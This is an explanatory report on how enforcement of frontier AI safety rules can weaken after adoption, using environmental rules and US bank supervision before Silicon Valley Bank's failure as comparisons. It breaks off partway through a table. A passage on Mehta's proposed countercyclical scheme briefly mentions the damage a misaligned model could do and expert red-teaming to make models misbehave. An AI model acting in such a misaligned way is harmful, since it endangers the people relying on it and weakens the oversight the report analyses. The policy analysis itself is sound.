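# How strictly frontier AI safety rules are enforced over time, and what other regulated industries show

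## What oversight intensity is and how it is measured

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and laws usually define them by the amount of computing used to train them. Governments have recently begun to write safety rules for the companies that build these models. The European Union has a binding statute, three American states have passed laws, and the United Kingdom relies on voluntary commitments. Under these rules, developers are generally expected to assess their models for serious dangers, disclose how they manage those dangers, and report incidents.

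Oversight intensity is how closely a regulator checks the firms under its rules and how firmly it acts on what it finds. Once a safety rule for frontier models is in force, oversight intensity can rise or fall even if the text of the law doesn't change.

### The rule as written and the rule as applied

Formal stringency is how demanding the rules are as written, including whom they cover, what they require and what the penalties are. A town that lowers its speed limit from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour has raised formal stringency. Applied stringency is how demanding the rules are in practice, given the inspections, findings and sanctions that follow. If the police in that town never stop anyone driving under 45, drivers will soon treat 45 as the limit. Relative decline is a fall in oversight intensity caused by the regulator's task growing while its resources do not. If traffic in the town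 doubles and the police still have only two patrol cars, each driver's chance of being checked falls by about half.

Much of the work on measuring strictness comes from environmental policy. The Green Growth Knowledge Platform's *Measuring Environmental Action and Economic Performance in Developing Countries* (2015) maps the indicators in more than 60 studies and makes the same distinction between de jure stringency (the legislation) and de facto stringency (enforcement, firms' response and results). Shimshack (2014), in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, calls environmental laws without monitoring and enforcement "largely nonbinding guidance".

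A government that wants to lower costs for firms can therefore either rewrite a regulation or enforce the existing one less, as *Trade competition and environmental regulations* (Cao and Prakash, 2012) describes for pollution rules under trade pressure. According to the Green Growth Knowledge Platform's account of their work, environmental groups are more likely to fight a rewritten law than to notice fewer inspections, so weaker enforcement carries less political risk. A government can weaken enforcement by cutting the enforcement budget, revising the scale of fines or changing administrative policy. It is uncertain whether this carries over to AI. A handful of famous developers attract far more press attention than thousands of factories do, but outsiders can seldom tell how thoroughly a government team tested a model, and testing can become shallower without any change in the law.

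Even formal stringency is hard to put on one scale, because a single law can loosen the rules for some and tighten them for others. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the package postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, but added two prohibitions and gave new inspection powers to the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

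Exemptions for existing facilities and products can also make a law look stricter than it is. The US Clean Air Act sets tougher standards for new sources of pollution than for old ones, so a researcher who scores only the new-source standard will overrate the law's strictness. The AI Act similarly exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when its duties start to apply, unless their design changes significantly.

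How specific the rules are also matters. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) compares high-level principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. Principles adapt better, but they cost more to enforce and give developers less certainty. Their strictness also depends more on who decides what counts as safe, so two regulators could apply the same principle very differently. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, overseeing developers closely and urgently building up regulators' capacity. They expect the rules to become more specific over time.

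Published comparisons of AI policy mostly cover formal policy rather than its enforcement. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the official instruments of seven countries and the EU, partly on whether the responsible institutions look able to carry out their commitments. It states that the scores do not estimate enforcement success, so a country's score could stay the same for years even if its regulator stopped making inquiries.

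### Four kinds of measure

*Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence* (Coglianese, 2015) groups the ways of judging a regulator by whether they assess its organisational characteristics, its actions or the resulting outcomes. An OECD scheme for regulators' performance indicators similarly runs from inputs through processes and outputs to direct outcomes. To track oversight over time, it helps to separate four kinds of measure: inputs, activity, findings and sanctions, and outcomes.

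Inputs are staff, budget, equipment and access. They are the easiest to track because public bodies usually publish them every year, and they change early. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) recommends collecting them because a policy on the books may have few resources behind it. The budget shows whether the policy has a chance to succeed, but not whether it will. A payroll figure does not distinguish a specialist who can design a test for bioweapons knowledge from someone who files the results. It also does not show whether a developer gave the testers the full model or a restricted version, or how much notice it gave them. Most importantly, a staff count does not measure how much work the staff have to do.

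Activity covers inspections, information requests and tests. The most common mistake in measuring it is to count all inspections equally, though one may take an afternoon and another half a year. A fall in the count may even be a good sign, if the regulator has moved staff from routine visits to the riskiest firms. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* makes the more basic objection that an agency credited for the number of inspections it carries out or violations it detects has an incentive to keep compliance low, since low compliance leads to more of both. The OECD would rather judge agencies by safety and health, with improvements in compliance as an intermediate step.

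Findings and sanctions range from a warning telephone call to a heavy fine. They come closest to firmness, and they are also the easiest to misread. Take two imaginary regulators, each responsible for 100 firms. One inspects all 100, finds that 2 are breaking the rules and fines both. The other inspects 5, finds 2 offenders and fines both. The annual reports show two fines each. But if the five firms were typical, around 40 of the second regulator's firms are breaking the rules and it has caught 2 of them. Few fines can mean good compliance or no checking, and only the inspection figures tell these apart. (They can also mean that the regulator settles matters privately, which neither figure would show.)

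A rise in fines is also hard to interpret, because it may come from a tougher regulator or from worse behaviour by firms. Firms break fewer rules when they expect punishment, so a feared regulator may rarely need to punish them. Fines can also be absent because the regulator cannot yet impose them. According to The Legal 500, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models only since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves began to apply, so the absence of fines during that first year is not evidence of either lenient enforcement or good compliance.

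Outcomes are the accidents, illnesses or bank failures that the rules exist to prevent. They are what people ultimately care about, but they are poor evidence about the regulator, at least in the short run. The OECD notes that results are hard to attribute to inspections, some data are unreliable, and effects may arrive long after the work that caused them. Coglianese reports that experts disagree about how much this matters. Malcolm Sparrow, a scholar of regulation, has argued that agencies should not feel obliged to prove that their own work caused an improvement. That may be reasonable for an agency deciding whether to move on to the next problem, but it is less useful to anyone trying to find out whether oversight has weakened.

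Outcomes are an even weaker measure of oversight when disasters are rare. If an industry has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, its chance of going ten years without one is about 90% (0.99^10). If oversight weakened until the annual risk tripled to 3%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be about 74%. A regulator that relied on accident statistics would therefore probably see no sign of the increased risk in ten years, and no reason to change anything.

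Each measure fails in a different way, so they work best in combination. Fines are more informative alongside inspections, and inspections alongside the staff hours spent on each. Coglianese calls this triangulation and notes that it is hard to decide what to believe when the measures disagree.

### A worked example of relative decline

Suppose a government body employs 40 evaluators and developers release 20 frontier models a year, which gives two staff-years per release. If a proper examination also takes two staff-years, coverage (the work available divided by the work needed) is 100%.

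A few years later developers release 40 models a year. The models can also do more, for instance by operating computers on their own for long stretches, and a proper examination of each now takes twice the testing, or four staff-years. The body still has its 40 evaluators. In symbols, with S for staff, N for releases and h for the staff-years that each release needs:

coverage = S / (N × h) = 40 / (40 × 4) = 25%

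Coverage has fallen to a quarter of what is needed, although the budget, the law and the evaluators' effort have not changed. The evaluators could examine ten models properly and ignore the other thirty, or give all forty a quarter of the attention they need. If they choose the latter, the number of models tested per year doubles, which could appear as growth in an annual report.

Even a 50% increase in staff, to 60 evaluators, would raise coverage only to 37.5%. Restoring full coverage would take 160 evaluators. Coverage falls whenever the need for evaluators grows faster than the staff, and the wider the gap between the two growth rates, the faster it falls. If the need grows by 40% a year and the staff by 10%, coverage halves in a little under three years.

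Several things could reduce this decline. Software might let each evaluator do twice the work, which would bring coverage back to 50%. Not every release needs a full examination, and if 20 of the 40 were minor updates needing one staff-year each, the total need would be 100 staff-years and coverage would be 40%. Relative decline is therefore not inevitable, and a doubling of releases does not prove that it has happened. Proving it requires an estimate of the need as well as a count of the staff, and for frontier AI the need is harder to determine.

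### Four causes that can look alike

If a regulator carries out half as many inspections as it did five years ago, the remedy depends on why the number fell, which cannot be determined from the count alone.

Regulatory complacency is a loss of vigilance that occurs when regulators take a period without disasters as proof that the danger is small. Inspectors keep their budget and powers but stop expecting to find problems. Regulatory capture is a regulator's steady shift towards the interests of the firms it oversees. Captured regulators may keep inspecting at the same rate, so a better sign of capture is how they handle the findings, for instance whether managers repeatedly overrule their own staff in the firm's favour.

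Deliberate deregulation is an open decision by a government or legislature to ask less of firms. A recent example from outside the frontier rules is Colorado, where the governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 general AI law in May 2026. The new law is based on giving notice. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. A decision like this is at least visible, and voters can reverse it. It may also correct a mistake, if the old rule was too strict for the danger it addressed. A measure of oversight intensity cannot show whether the rule was too strict.

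Officials lack capacity when they want to check but can't because they are short of people, skills, tools or access. In the recitals, EU legislators attributed the postponement of the EU's high-risk duties partly to this kind of problem, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The categories overlap. A legislature that dislikes a law can leave it in place and underfund the agency, which people inside the agency will see as a lack of capacity and outsiders will see as deregulation. Coglianese asks whether a regulator deserves blame for low funding or a narrow mandate that others imposed on it, and suggests that it may deserve some if it never tried to obtain more. When studying an industry's history, it is worth finding out who made the decision, because extra money does little for a captured regulator and a new ethics code won't fix understaffing.

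### The frontier AI rules so far

The table shows the position at the start of December 2026. Its baseline is each rule as adopted, which may already be a compromise. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying, before there was anything to enforce. The law's practical effect now depends partly on the implementation choices that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines a year after its passage.

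New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 imposed reporting requirements on the most advanced systems until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law since then, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). A bill called the FRONTIER Act is pending.

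| Jurisdiction | Rule | Adopted | In force | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | May 2024 | Act: 1 August 2024; duties: 2 August 2025; fines: 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
| US federal | Executive Order 14110; no comprehensive statute | 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | No statutory enforcer; a Commerce Department unit (CAISI, later CAISSI) tests models |
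| California | Senate Bill 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York | RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
| Illinois | Frontier AI law | By October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| United Kingdom | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (voluntary) | 2024 | No legal force | Nobody; the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models without statutory powers |

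Most of these rules are under two years old. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied for sixteen months and California's law for eleven, while New York's has yet to take effect. This record includes amendments and early staffing decisions, but it is far too short to show how a regulator behaves after a decade without serious incidents or after the firms it oversees change. Long-run evidence has to come from other industries, where regulators have faced similar pressures for much longer.

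## Why oversight might weaken after rules are adopted, and why it might not

Scholars of older industries have proposed several theories of why oversight weakens after a law passes. Others think rules seldom go away, or that legislators are often right to relax laws they wrote in a hurry. Much of this debate concerns finance, which has a three-century record of crashes and the laws that followed them.

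### Four theories of decline

The oldest of the four theories is that oversight weakens as regulators age. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, Bernstein (1955) argued that American regulatory commissions go through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. As a commission ages, it becomes rigid, loses general political support and is eventually captured. This theory dominated discussion of regulatory problems for decades, according to *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978).

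If Bernstein was right, agencies decline mostly with age and are unlikely to recover once old. Weingast (1978) instead proposed a "political cycles" model, in which politicians look after a large, loosely organised group, such as consumers, for as long as the issue wins votes. When it stops winning votes, producers come to dominate the agency, but the agency can recover if voters start to care again. The two accounts predict different levels of congressional funding for an agency, and Weingast used appropriations to test them against each other.

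In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, is enthusiastic about solving it, realises what the solution would cost and gradually loses interest. He added that agencies and programmes founded during the enthusiasm usually outlive it. Wall (2015), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, describes a similar course in financial regulation. Just after a crisis, opponents of stricter rules are politically suspect and may be short of money. Later the public's interest fades and the opponents regain some of their strength.

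Fading attention matters mainly because it weakens a rule's supporters more than the firms it regulates. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) explains this imbalance using the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "latent group", whose members share an interest but are too scattered to organise. Suppose a rule costs ten firms $10 million a year each and is worth $2 a year to each of 100 million people. The benefits are twice the costs ($200 million against $100 million), but each firm has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will write a letter to defend a benefit of $2 a year.

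A crisis changes this for a while, because it gives ambitious politicians a reason to do the organising themselves. Once the crisis has passed, the better organised side regains control. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A reform law passes, agencies implement it more and more half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and finally the legislature erodes the law itself. In the previous section's terms, applied stringency falls before formal stringency does. Coffee thinks the problem is worst for systemic risk, the danger that the whole financial system fails together. Even the groups that usually speak for investors may side with the banks on this, because curbing the risk could reduce lending and jobs.

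In a 2009 learning model by the economist Joshua Aizenman, oversight can weaken even if every official is honest and no firm lobbies. People judge how much regulation they need from what they have experienced, so a long period without a crisis lowers their support for it. Aizenman calls this a paradox: "the better the regulator's performance, the lower the demand for its services." The costs of regulation are visible, but nobody knows which people a prevented crisis would have ruined, so those people can't defend the regulator.

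### Ten booms that ended in a crash

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, tests whether governments behave this way by examining ten financial booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the American and European crises of the late 2000s. Dagher started from a well-known list of the ten biggest bubbles by the economic historians Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber. He left out the two earliest crises, as well as a sovereign debt crisis because he studied only booms in private credit or the stock market. He also split some recent crises that the list had grouped together. Nine of his ten cases appear on the list in some form. For each case, he used existing histories to judge whether the government was loosening or tightening its policy, counting enforcement and supervision as well as laws.

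Governments fairly consistently loosened rules and supervision while markets were rising, often subsidising credit as well, and tightened sharply after the crash. In a shorter account of the same work, Dagher writes that deregulation preceded every episode since the crisis of 1825. Reliable figures on supervisors' funding or staffing exist for only some of the cases, including some from the United States, Japan and Spain. In those cases, funding or staffing fell during the boom and jumped after the crisis, which fits Weingast's model better than Bernstein's. Sweden's banking crisis of the early 1990s fits the pattern least well, and Dagher wonders whether good governance explains why.

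The timing was much less regular. Britain's Parliament passed the Bubble Act in 1720 to restrict new joint-stock companies and repealed it about a century later, at the height of the next great bubble. The Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking in the United States, lasted from 1933 to 1999. Congress eased securities laws in the 1990s and tightened them again within a few years. These intervals vary too much to predict when frontier AI rules might be loosened or tightened.

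Dagher's cases also can't show that loosening oversight causes crises, because Dagher chose only booms that ended in one. Suppose governments loosened oversight in 40 of 50 booms, and 8 of those 40 ended in a crisis, as did 2 of the other 10. The crisis rate would be 20% either way, so loosening would have made no difference. But a researcher who looked only at the ten crises would find loosening in eight of them and might well conclude that it was to blame. Ruling this out would require studying booms that ended without a crisis too. It would also help to have someone rate the supervision without knowing how each boom ended, since historians of a crisis have a reason to look for lax supervisors.

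The evidence is stronger for the other half of the cycle, in which a crash leads to stricter rules, because crashes are the right cases to study for that question. Dagher also reports a comparison across countries in which banking crises that cost taxpayers more predicted a stronger regulatory response. Japan was an exception, as its government was lenient with its banks for years and put off reform until the late 1990s.

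### Ten quiet years

Aizenman's theory raises the question of how much anyone should learn from a calm period. Suppose hazards serious enough to cause a disaster arise at a rate of h a year, and oversight prevents a share e of them from doing harm. Disasters then occur at a rate of h(1 − e) a year. If hazards arise independently, the chance of t years without a disaster is exp(−h(1 − e)t).

One hypothetical industry has a hazard every five years on average, and its regulator stops nine in ten of them. Another has a hazard every fifty years on average, and its regulator stops none.

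| | Dangerous industry, effective oversight | Safe industry, useless oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards a year (h) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Share prevented (e) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Disasters a year, h(1 − e) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of ten quiet years | 82% | 82% |
| Chance of a disaster in the next ten years if oversight stops | 86% | 18% |

Ten years without a disaster are equally likely in both industries, so such a record is no evidence of which industry we are in. But closing the agency would very probably lead to a disaster in the first industry, while in the second it would save money without reducing safety.

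Quiet years are still useful evidence. They count against a third possibility, a dangerous industry with useless oversight (h = 0.2, e = 0), which would have only a 14% chance of ten quiet years. After such a decade, someone who began by thinking all three equally likely should give the first two about 46% each and the third about 8%. The probability that the industry is dangerous falls from 67% to 54%, so some loss of concern is reasonable. People become complacent when they treat the calm as proof of safety, which can also happen inside AI companies when staff skip a precaution and nothing goes wrong.

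A better way to tell the two industries apart is to count the hazards that the regulator stopped. The dangerous industry would average 1.8 over ten years (0.2 × 0.9 × 10), with a 17% chance of none, while the safe industry with useless oversight would always have none. But the count leaves out hazards that firms avoid because they expect an inspection, and an agency worried about its budget may be tempted to describe small findings as disasters averted.

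### The case for relaxing rules

The argument so far assumes that the original rules were worth keeping, but Romano (2014), in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, argues that laws passed in a financial crisis often aren't. Legislators have to be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong. As Wall points out, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of American financial regulation, six months before the commission investigating the crisis published its report. With no time to design a remedy, legislators adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared, often for different problems. Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals. Its governance requirements, such as fully independent audit committees, had little support in the research available at the time.

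More time and expertise would not necessarily solve this. Romano's second example is the Basel accords, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Central bankers and supervisors negotiated them over years, mostly out of public view. In her view the accords still made the 2008 crisis worse, because they favoured mortgage assets and so encouraged banks worldwide to hold the same investments. Firms also respond to rules in ways nobody can predict well. If she is right about Basel, the share e in the calculation above can be negative, and removing a rule can make an industry safer.

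Mistakes of this kind are slow to undo, because a repeal has to get through both chambers of Congress and past the president. According to Romano, Glass-Steagall survived for decades after a broad consensus had formed that it was flawed. It took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one costly auditing requirement of Sarbanes-Oxley. Dagher counts the end of Glass-Steagall as loosening during a boom, while Romano sees it as a correction that came far too late. Dagher's study cannot settle who is right, because he takes no position on how much regulation is best.

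Wall adds that firms adapt to existing rules and some end up better off, for instance because they can comply more cheaply than a new competitor could. Those firms then use their influence to keep the rules. This reverses part of Coffee's argument, since here organised businesses protect the regulation. The American states' experience with "sunset" laws, under which an agency or statute expires unless the legislature renews it, also suggests that institutions are hard to abolish. In the late 1970s, 35 state legislatures passed such laws to review their agencies. The reviews closed some agencies, but no major ones.

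Coffee accepts that reform laws often contain flaws, but he thinks that legislators and agencies usually remove them quickly and that the greater danger is too little reform. Romano replies that a correction that takes eight years is not quick. She also thinks he contradicts himself, because an administrative process that business controls could not be relied on to make sensible corrections. This second point seems too strong. Firms object to rules that cost them money, whether or not the rules work, so the same lobbying could remove bad provisions along with good ones. Her objection to his picture of politics is more persuasive, because unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby on financial rules all the time, and businesses often disagree among themselves. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the people the rules protect have similarly strong organisations.

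The claims that rules accumulate and that oversight decays can also both be true, because Romano and Wall mostly describe formal stringency, while Coffee's curve begins with a fall in applied stringency. Wall notes, for example, that by the time Congress repealed Glass-Steagall, the Federal Reserve had already reinterpreted it to let commercial banking groups become important players in investment banking.

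### Telling correction from complacency

Suppose a legislature drops a testing requirement for AI models after five years without a serious incident. To judge whether this corrects a mistake, one should look first at what people learned about the requirement in that time. The legislature would have a good reason to drop it if the tests never found anything that cheaper tests had missed, or if the danger they were meant to detect turned out to be minor. The lack of serious incidents is a weak reason on its own.

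The legislature's other cuts also help distinguish a correction from complacency. A correction should target the provisions that failed, whereas complacency is more likely to lead to general cuts in staff and inspections. Cuts to monitoring are the most worrying sign, because monitoring is how anyone would find out that relaxing the rule was a mistake. A legislature confident in its reasons can say in advance what it expects to happen and what result would make it restore the rule. Another sign is whether the same regulator has tightened other rules when the evidence supported it.

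Lobbying and a booming market are reasons for suspicion when oversight weakens, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. A firm that says a rule is useless may be right, and it will lobby against the rule whether or not it is.

The strongest evidence would come from relaxing a rule for some firms and keeping it for others. Romano recommends small experiments of this kind, using waivers. If the rule is meant to prevent rare catastrophes, waiting to see which group has more of them would take too long and could allow too much harm. The experiment would have to compare near misses or the dangerous faults that inspectors find, with equal effort spent looking for them in both groups.

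### Remedies

If agencies decay because they age, the obvious response is to review or reorganise them periodically. If the cause is fading attention, it makes sense to secure funding and legal powers while the public still cares. Wall advises analysts to develop proposals before a crisis, so that legislators have sound ones to pass in the short time available. If people mistake calm for safety, regulators could publish the hazards they stopped, with enough detail for outsiders to check.

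Romano's remedy is for laws passed in a crisis to expire after five or six years unless the legislature renews them. Each law would state the criteria for its own review, and a funded panel of independent experts would use them to recommend repeal, revision or renewal. If the responsible committees did not act on the recommendation by a deadline, it would go to a vote anyway. Coffee fears that the financial industry would capture such reviews, and would rather let agencies grant exemptions. Romano answers that public hearings are harder to capture than quiet decisions within an agency. But she concedes that voters will probably have moved on to other concerns by the time of the review, which is when Downs and Coffee would expect organised interests to do best.

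Under a sunset clause, a law expires if the legislature does nothing, so its opponents only need to block a vote. For this reason, Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wanted programmes to continue by default. Romano would keep the expiry date but limit delaying tactics in the vote. She acknowledges that the evidence on sunset reviews is thin and mostly qualitative, but it does show that programmes can survive review. In 1974, for example, Congress created the federal regulator of commodity futures with an expiry date and has never abolished it.

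A different approach, suggested by Dagher's pattern, is to make rules tighten automatically when an industry is booming. Basel III, the version of the accords agreed after the 2008 crisis, includes a "countercyclical buffer" that requires banks to hold extra capital when credit is growing unusually fast relative to the economy. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an equivalent for frontier AI, starting with the models that developers use internally, which most existing rules do not cover.

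Under Mehta's scheme, each model would need safeguards in proportion to three scores:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the model's training compute by a score for autonomy and a score for reach, both between 0 and 1.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. With illustrative weights of 1.0 for full access and 0.2 for ordinary outside access, 100 hours by a fully independent outsider might count as only 20.
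- The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

A model that scored high for potential damage, had undergone little testing or behaved unstably would face stricter controls, such as isolation from networks, limits on its use of tools, a slower rollout or an independent audit. A Capability Surge Index would make the scheme countercyclical. It would track how fast potential damage is growing across the leading developers, benchmark trends and whether models have crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When the index rose, a government coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten the controls for everyone. When progress slowed, the controls could be relaxed, which Mehta thinks would help the scheme survive changes of government.

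Given the quiet-years problem, the index has one clear advantage, which is that it responds to growth in capability without waiting for accidents. But nobody has tested it. Mehta assumes that governments will be receptive, that developers will comply, that the scores can guide policy without developers gaming them, and that two units of the US Commerce Department could legally run the system. Neither currently has the power to require incident reports. He also lists ways the comparison with banking fails: AI developers have no balance sheet of capabilities for an auditor to check, progress can speed up within weeks, and no central bank can step in after a failure. He acknowledges that the system could provide false assurance and proposes pilot exercises to test whether the scores work.

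The definition of the main score is also a problem, because Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading system at the time. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous without using more training compute, their autonomy scores would stay the same and the main input to the index would not move. The benchmark trends and capability thresholds might detect the change, depending on how well they were chosen.

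Even a well-designed index would leave the decision to people. Mehta gives the coordinator the final say over the controls, so a complacent or captured coordinator could publish a reasoned statement each time and leave the controls unchanged. Dagher concludes from three centuries of booms that politics can undo rules of this type.

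## United States bank supervision from the 2010 reforms to 2026

American bank regulation went through most of Dagher's cycle between 2010 and 2026. Congress tightened the rules after the 2008 crisis and relaxed them in 2018. Regulators tried to tighten them again after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, but by 2025 they had gone back to relaxing them. The case is unusually well documented because the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, published a long review of its supervision of the bank, including confidential letters and ratings.

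### What the Dodd-Frank Act required

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the Fed to set "enhanced prudential standards" for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital, liquidity, stress tests and resolution plans. Capital is the funding a bank gets from its owners, so it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay out cash at short notice. A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in an imagined crisis, and a resolution plan sets out how the authorities could wind the bank up if it failed.

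The Fed's Board in Washington writes these rules, and examiners at 12 regional Reserve Banks do most of the supervising. They rate each bank and send it confidential orders to fix weaknesses, called findings. The Fed also expanded supervision after the 2008 crisis, steadily adding supervision staff from 2009 to 2016.

### How the rules loosened

Regulators softened some of the standards while they were still writing them. The full liquidity coverage ratio rule requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the cash it could lose in 30 days of stress. Bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* says that many banks above $50 billion in assets faced a modified version that was effectively 70% as strict. Regulators proposed a second liquidity rule in 2016 but had not finished it by 2018. They had also let all but the largest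 banks leave unrealised losses on bonds out of their capital figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that this option existed before the 2018 law.

That law, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, raised the main threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. The American economy had grown by a little under 40% in dollar terms since 2010, so adjusting for growth alone would have raised the threshold to about $70 billion. The rest of the increase reflected a judgement that mid-sized banks did not need the strictest standards. *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (Russo, 2023) defends that judgement. Russo, the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, notes that the law passed the Senate with a two-thirds majority that included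 members of both parties. He also cites research finding that the largest banks tend to be more complex and to have lower capital ratios.

The law also let the Fed apply any of the standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets if it thought they were needed. In October 2019 the Fed instead adopted "tailoring" rules that sorted large banks into four categories and imposed much lighter requirements on the lowest, Category IV, so this second loosening was largely the Fed's own choice. Long transition periods also delayed the requirements that remained.

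### How supervisors' behaviour changed

The Fed also changed how it supervised banks, although the 2018 law did not require it to. In July 2018 it raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review estimates that this delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

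Less visible changes came from the leadership. In interviews for the review, supervisory staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, show due process and meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion. No formal policy required this. Staff inferred it from internal discussions and from what they saw happen to colleagues' work, and began to gather more evidence before issuing a finding or proposing enforcement. In some cases they took no enforcement action. In 2021, for example, they told Silicon Valley Bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

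Supervision staffing did fall relative to the size of the banking industry. Between 2016 and 2022 the industry's assets grew by 37% while the Fed's supervision headcount fell by 3%, leaving about 29% fewer supervisors per dollar of assets. Part of that drop reflects inflation, since consumer prices rose by roughly 22% and higher prices alone don't make a bank harder to examine. After adjusting for inflation, the drop is about 14%.

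The decline was much steeper at Silicon Valley Bank, where scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew rapidly. The pandemic explains part of the drop, but according to the Federal Reserve, the hours were already falling between 2017 and 2019. This is one bank, but the timing is compatible with Coffee's claim that enforcement weakens before the law does.

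### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and the venture capital firms that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which reduced the value of the bonds. Russo calculates that a ten-year government bond paying 1% is worth about 75 cents on the dollar once new bonds pay 4%. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and said it needed more capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed it. beSpacific reports that the Fed's inspector general put the cost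 to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

The bank then had 31 open findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as comparable banks. Examiners had issued the oldest in June 2019, two more in 2020, 12 in 2021, 15 in 2022 and one in January 2023, so almost half had been open for over a year. At least 13 concerned information technology and data security, such as who could log in to which systems. Six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021, but mentioned them only as advice or in conversation. They did not issue a formal finding until November 2022, less than four months before the failure.

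Supervisors were slow to act on what they found. A new, larger team took over in 2021, identified six serious weaknesses in liquidity management and considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. Together with staff in Washington, it decided it lacked the support for a downgrade because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The downgrade came in August 2022. Supervisors then spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement, which they had not delivered when the bank failed. The Fed's own quality checks did not reveal a problem either. Board staff rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision programmes "Strong" or "Effective" every year between 2018 and 2022.

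It is hard to judge how much of the delay came from the change in policy, as the review concedes. Its evidence about the burden of proof comes mainly from interviews after the failure, when examiners had an obvious reason to say that their superiors had held them back. Michael Barr, who led the review as the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, also favoured stricter rules. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, calls the conclusions about supervisory policy the most interesting in the review but also the most "nebulous". Earlier reviews of Fed supervision had raised similar problems, so a shift that began around 2018 cannot be the only cause. Still, the dropped agreement and the postponed downgrade are specific decisions, and interviewees widely linked the postponement to the higher burden of proof.

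### Would the old rules have caught it?

Critics accept much of this account but deny that the 2018 law caused the failure. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* blames the bank's managers, its supervisors, inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that examiners already had powerful tools but used them on the wrong things, working more like management consultants. The 13 findings on technology lend this argument some support. So does the inspector general's report, which concluded that supervisors had failed to scrutinise how rising rates affected the bank's investments, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed's supervision of SVB* (2023).

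The review compared the rules that applied in March 2023 with those a bank of the same size and type would have faced without the 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's changes. The Fed also estimated whether the bank would have met several of those rules.

| Requirement | Position in March 2023 | Under the earlier framework | Would it have caught the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Not yet applied | Full ratio, disclosed quarterly | Probably: the bank was below 100% at every month-end from March 2022 |
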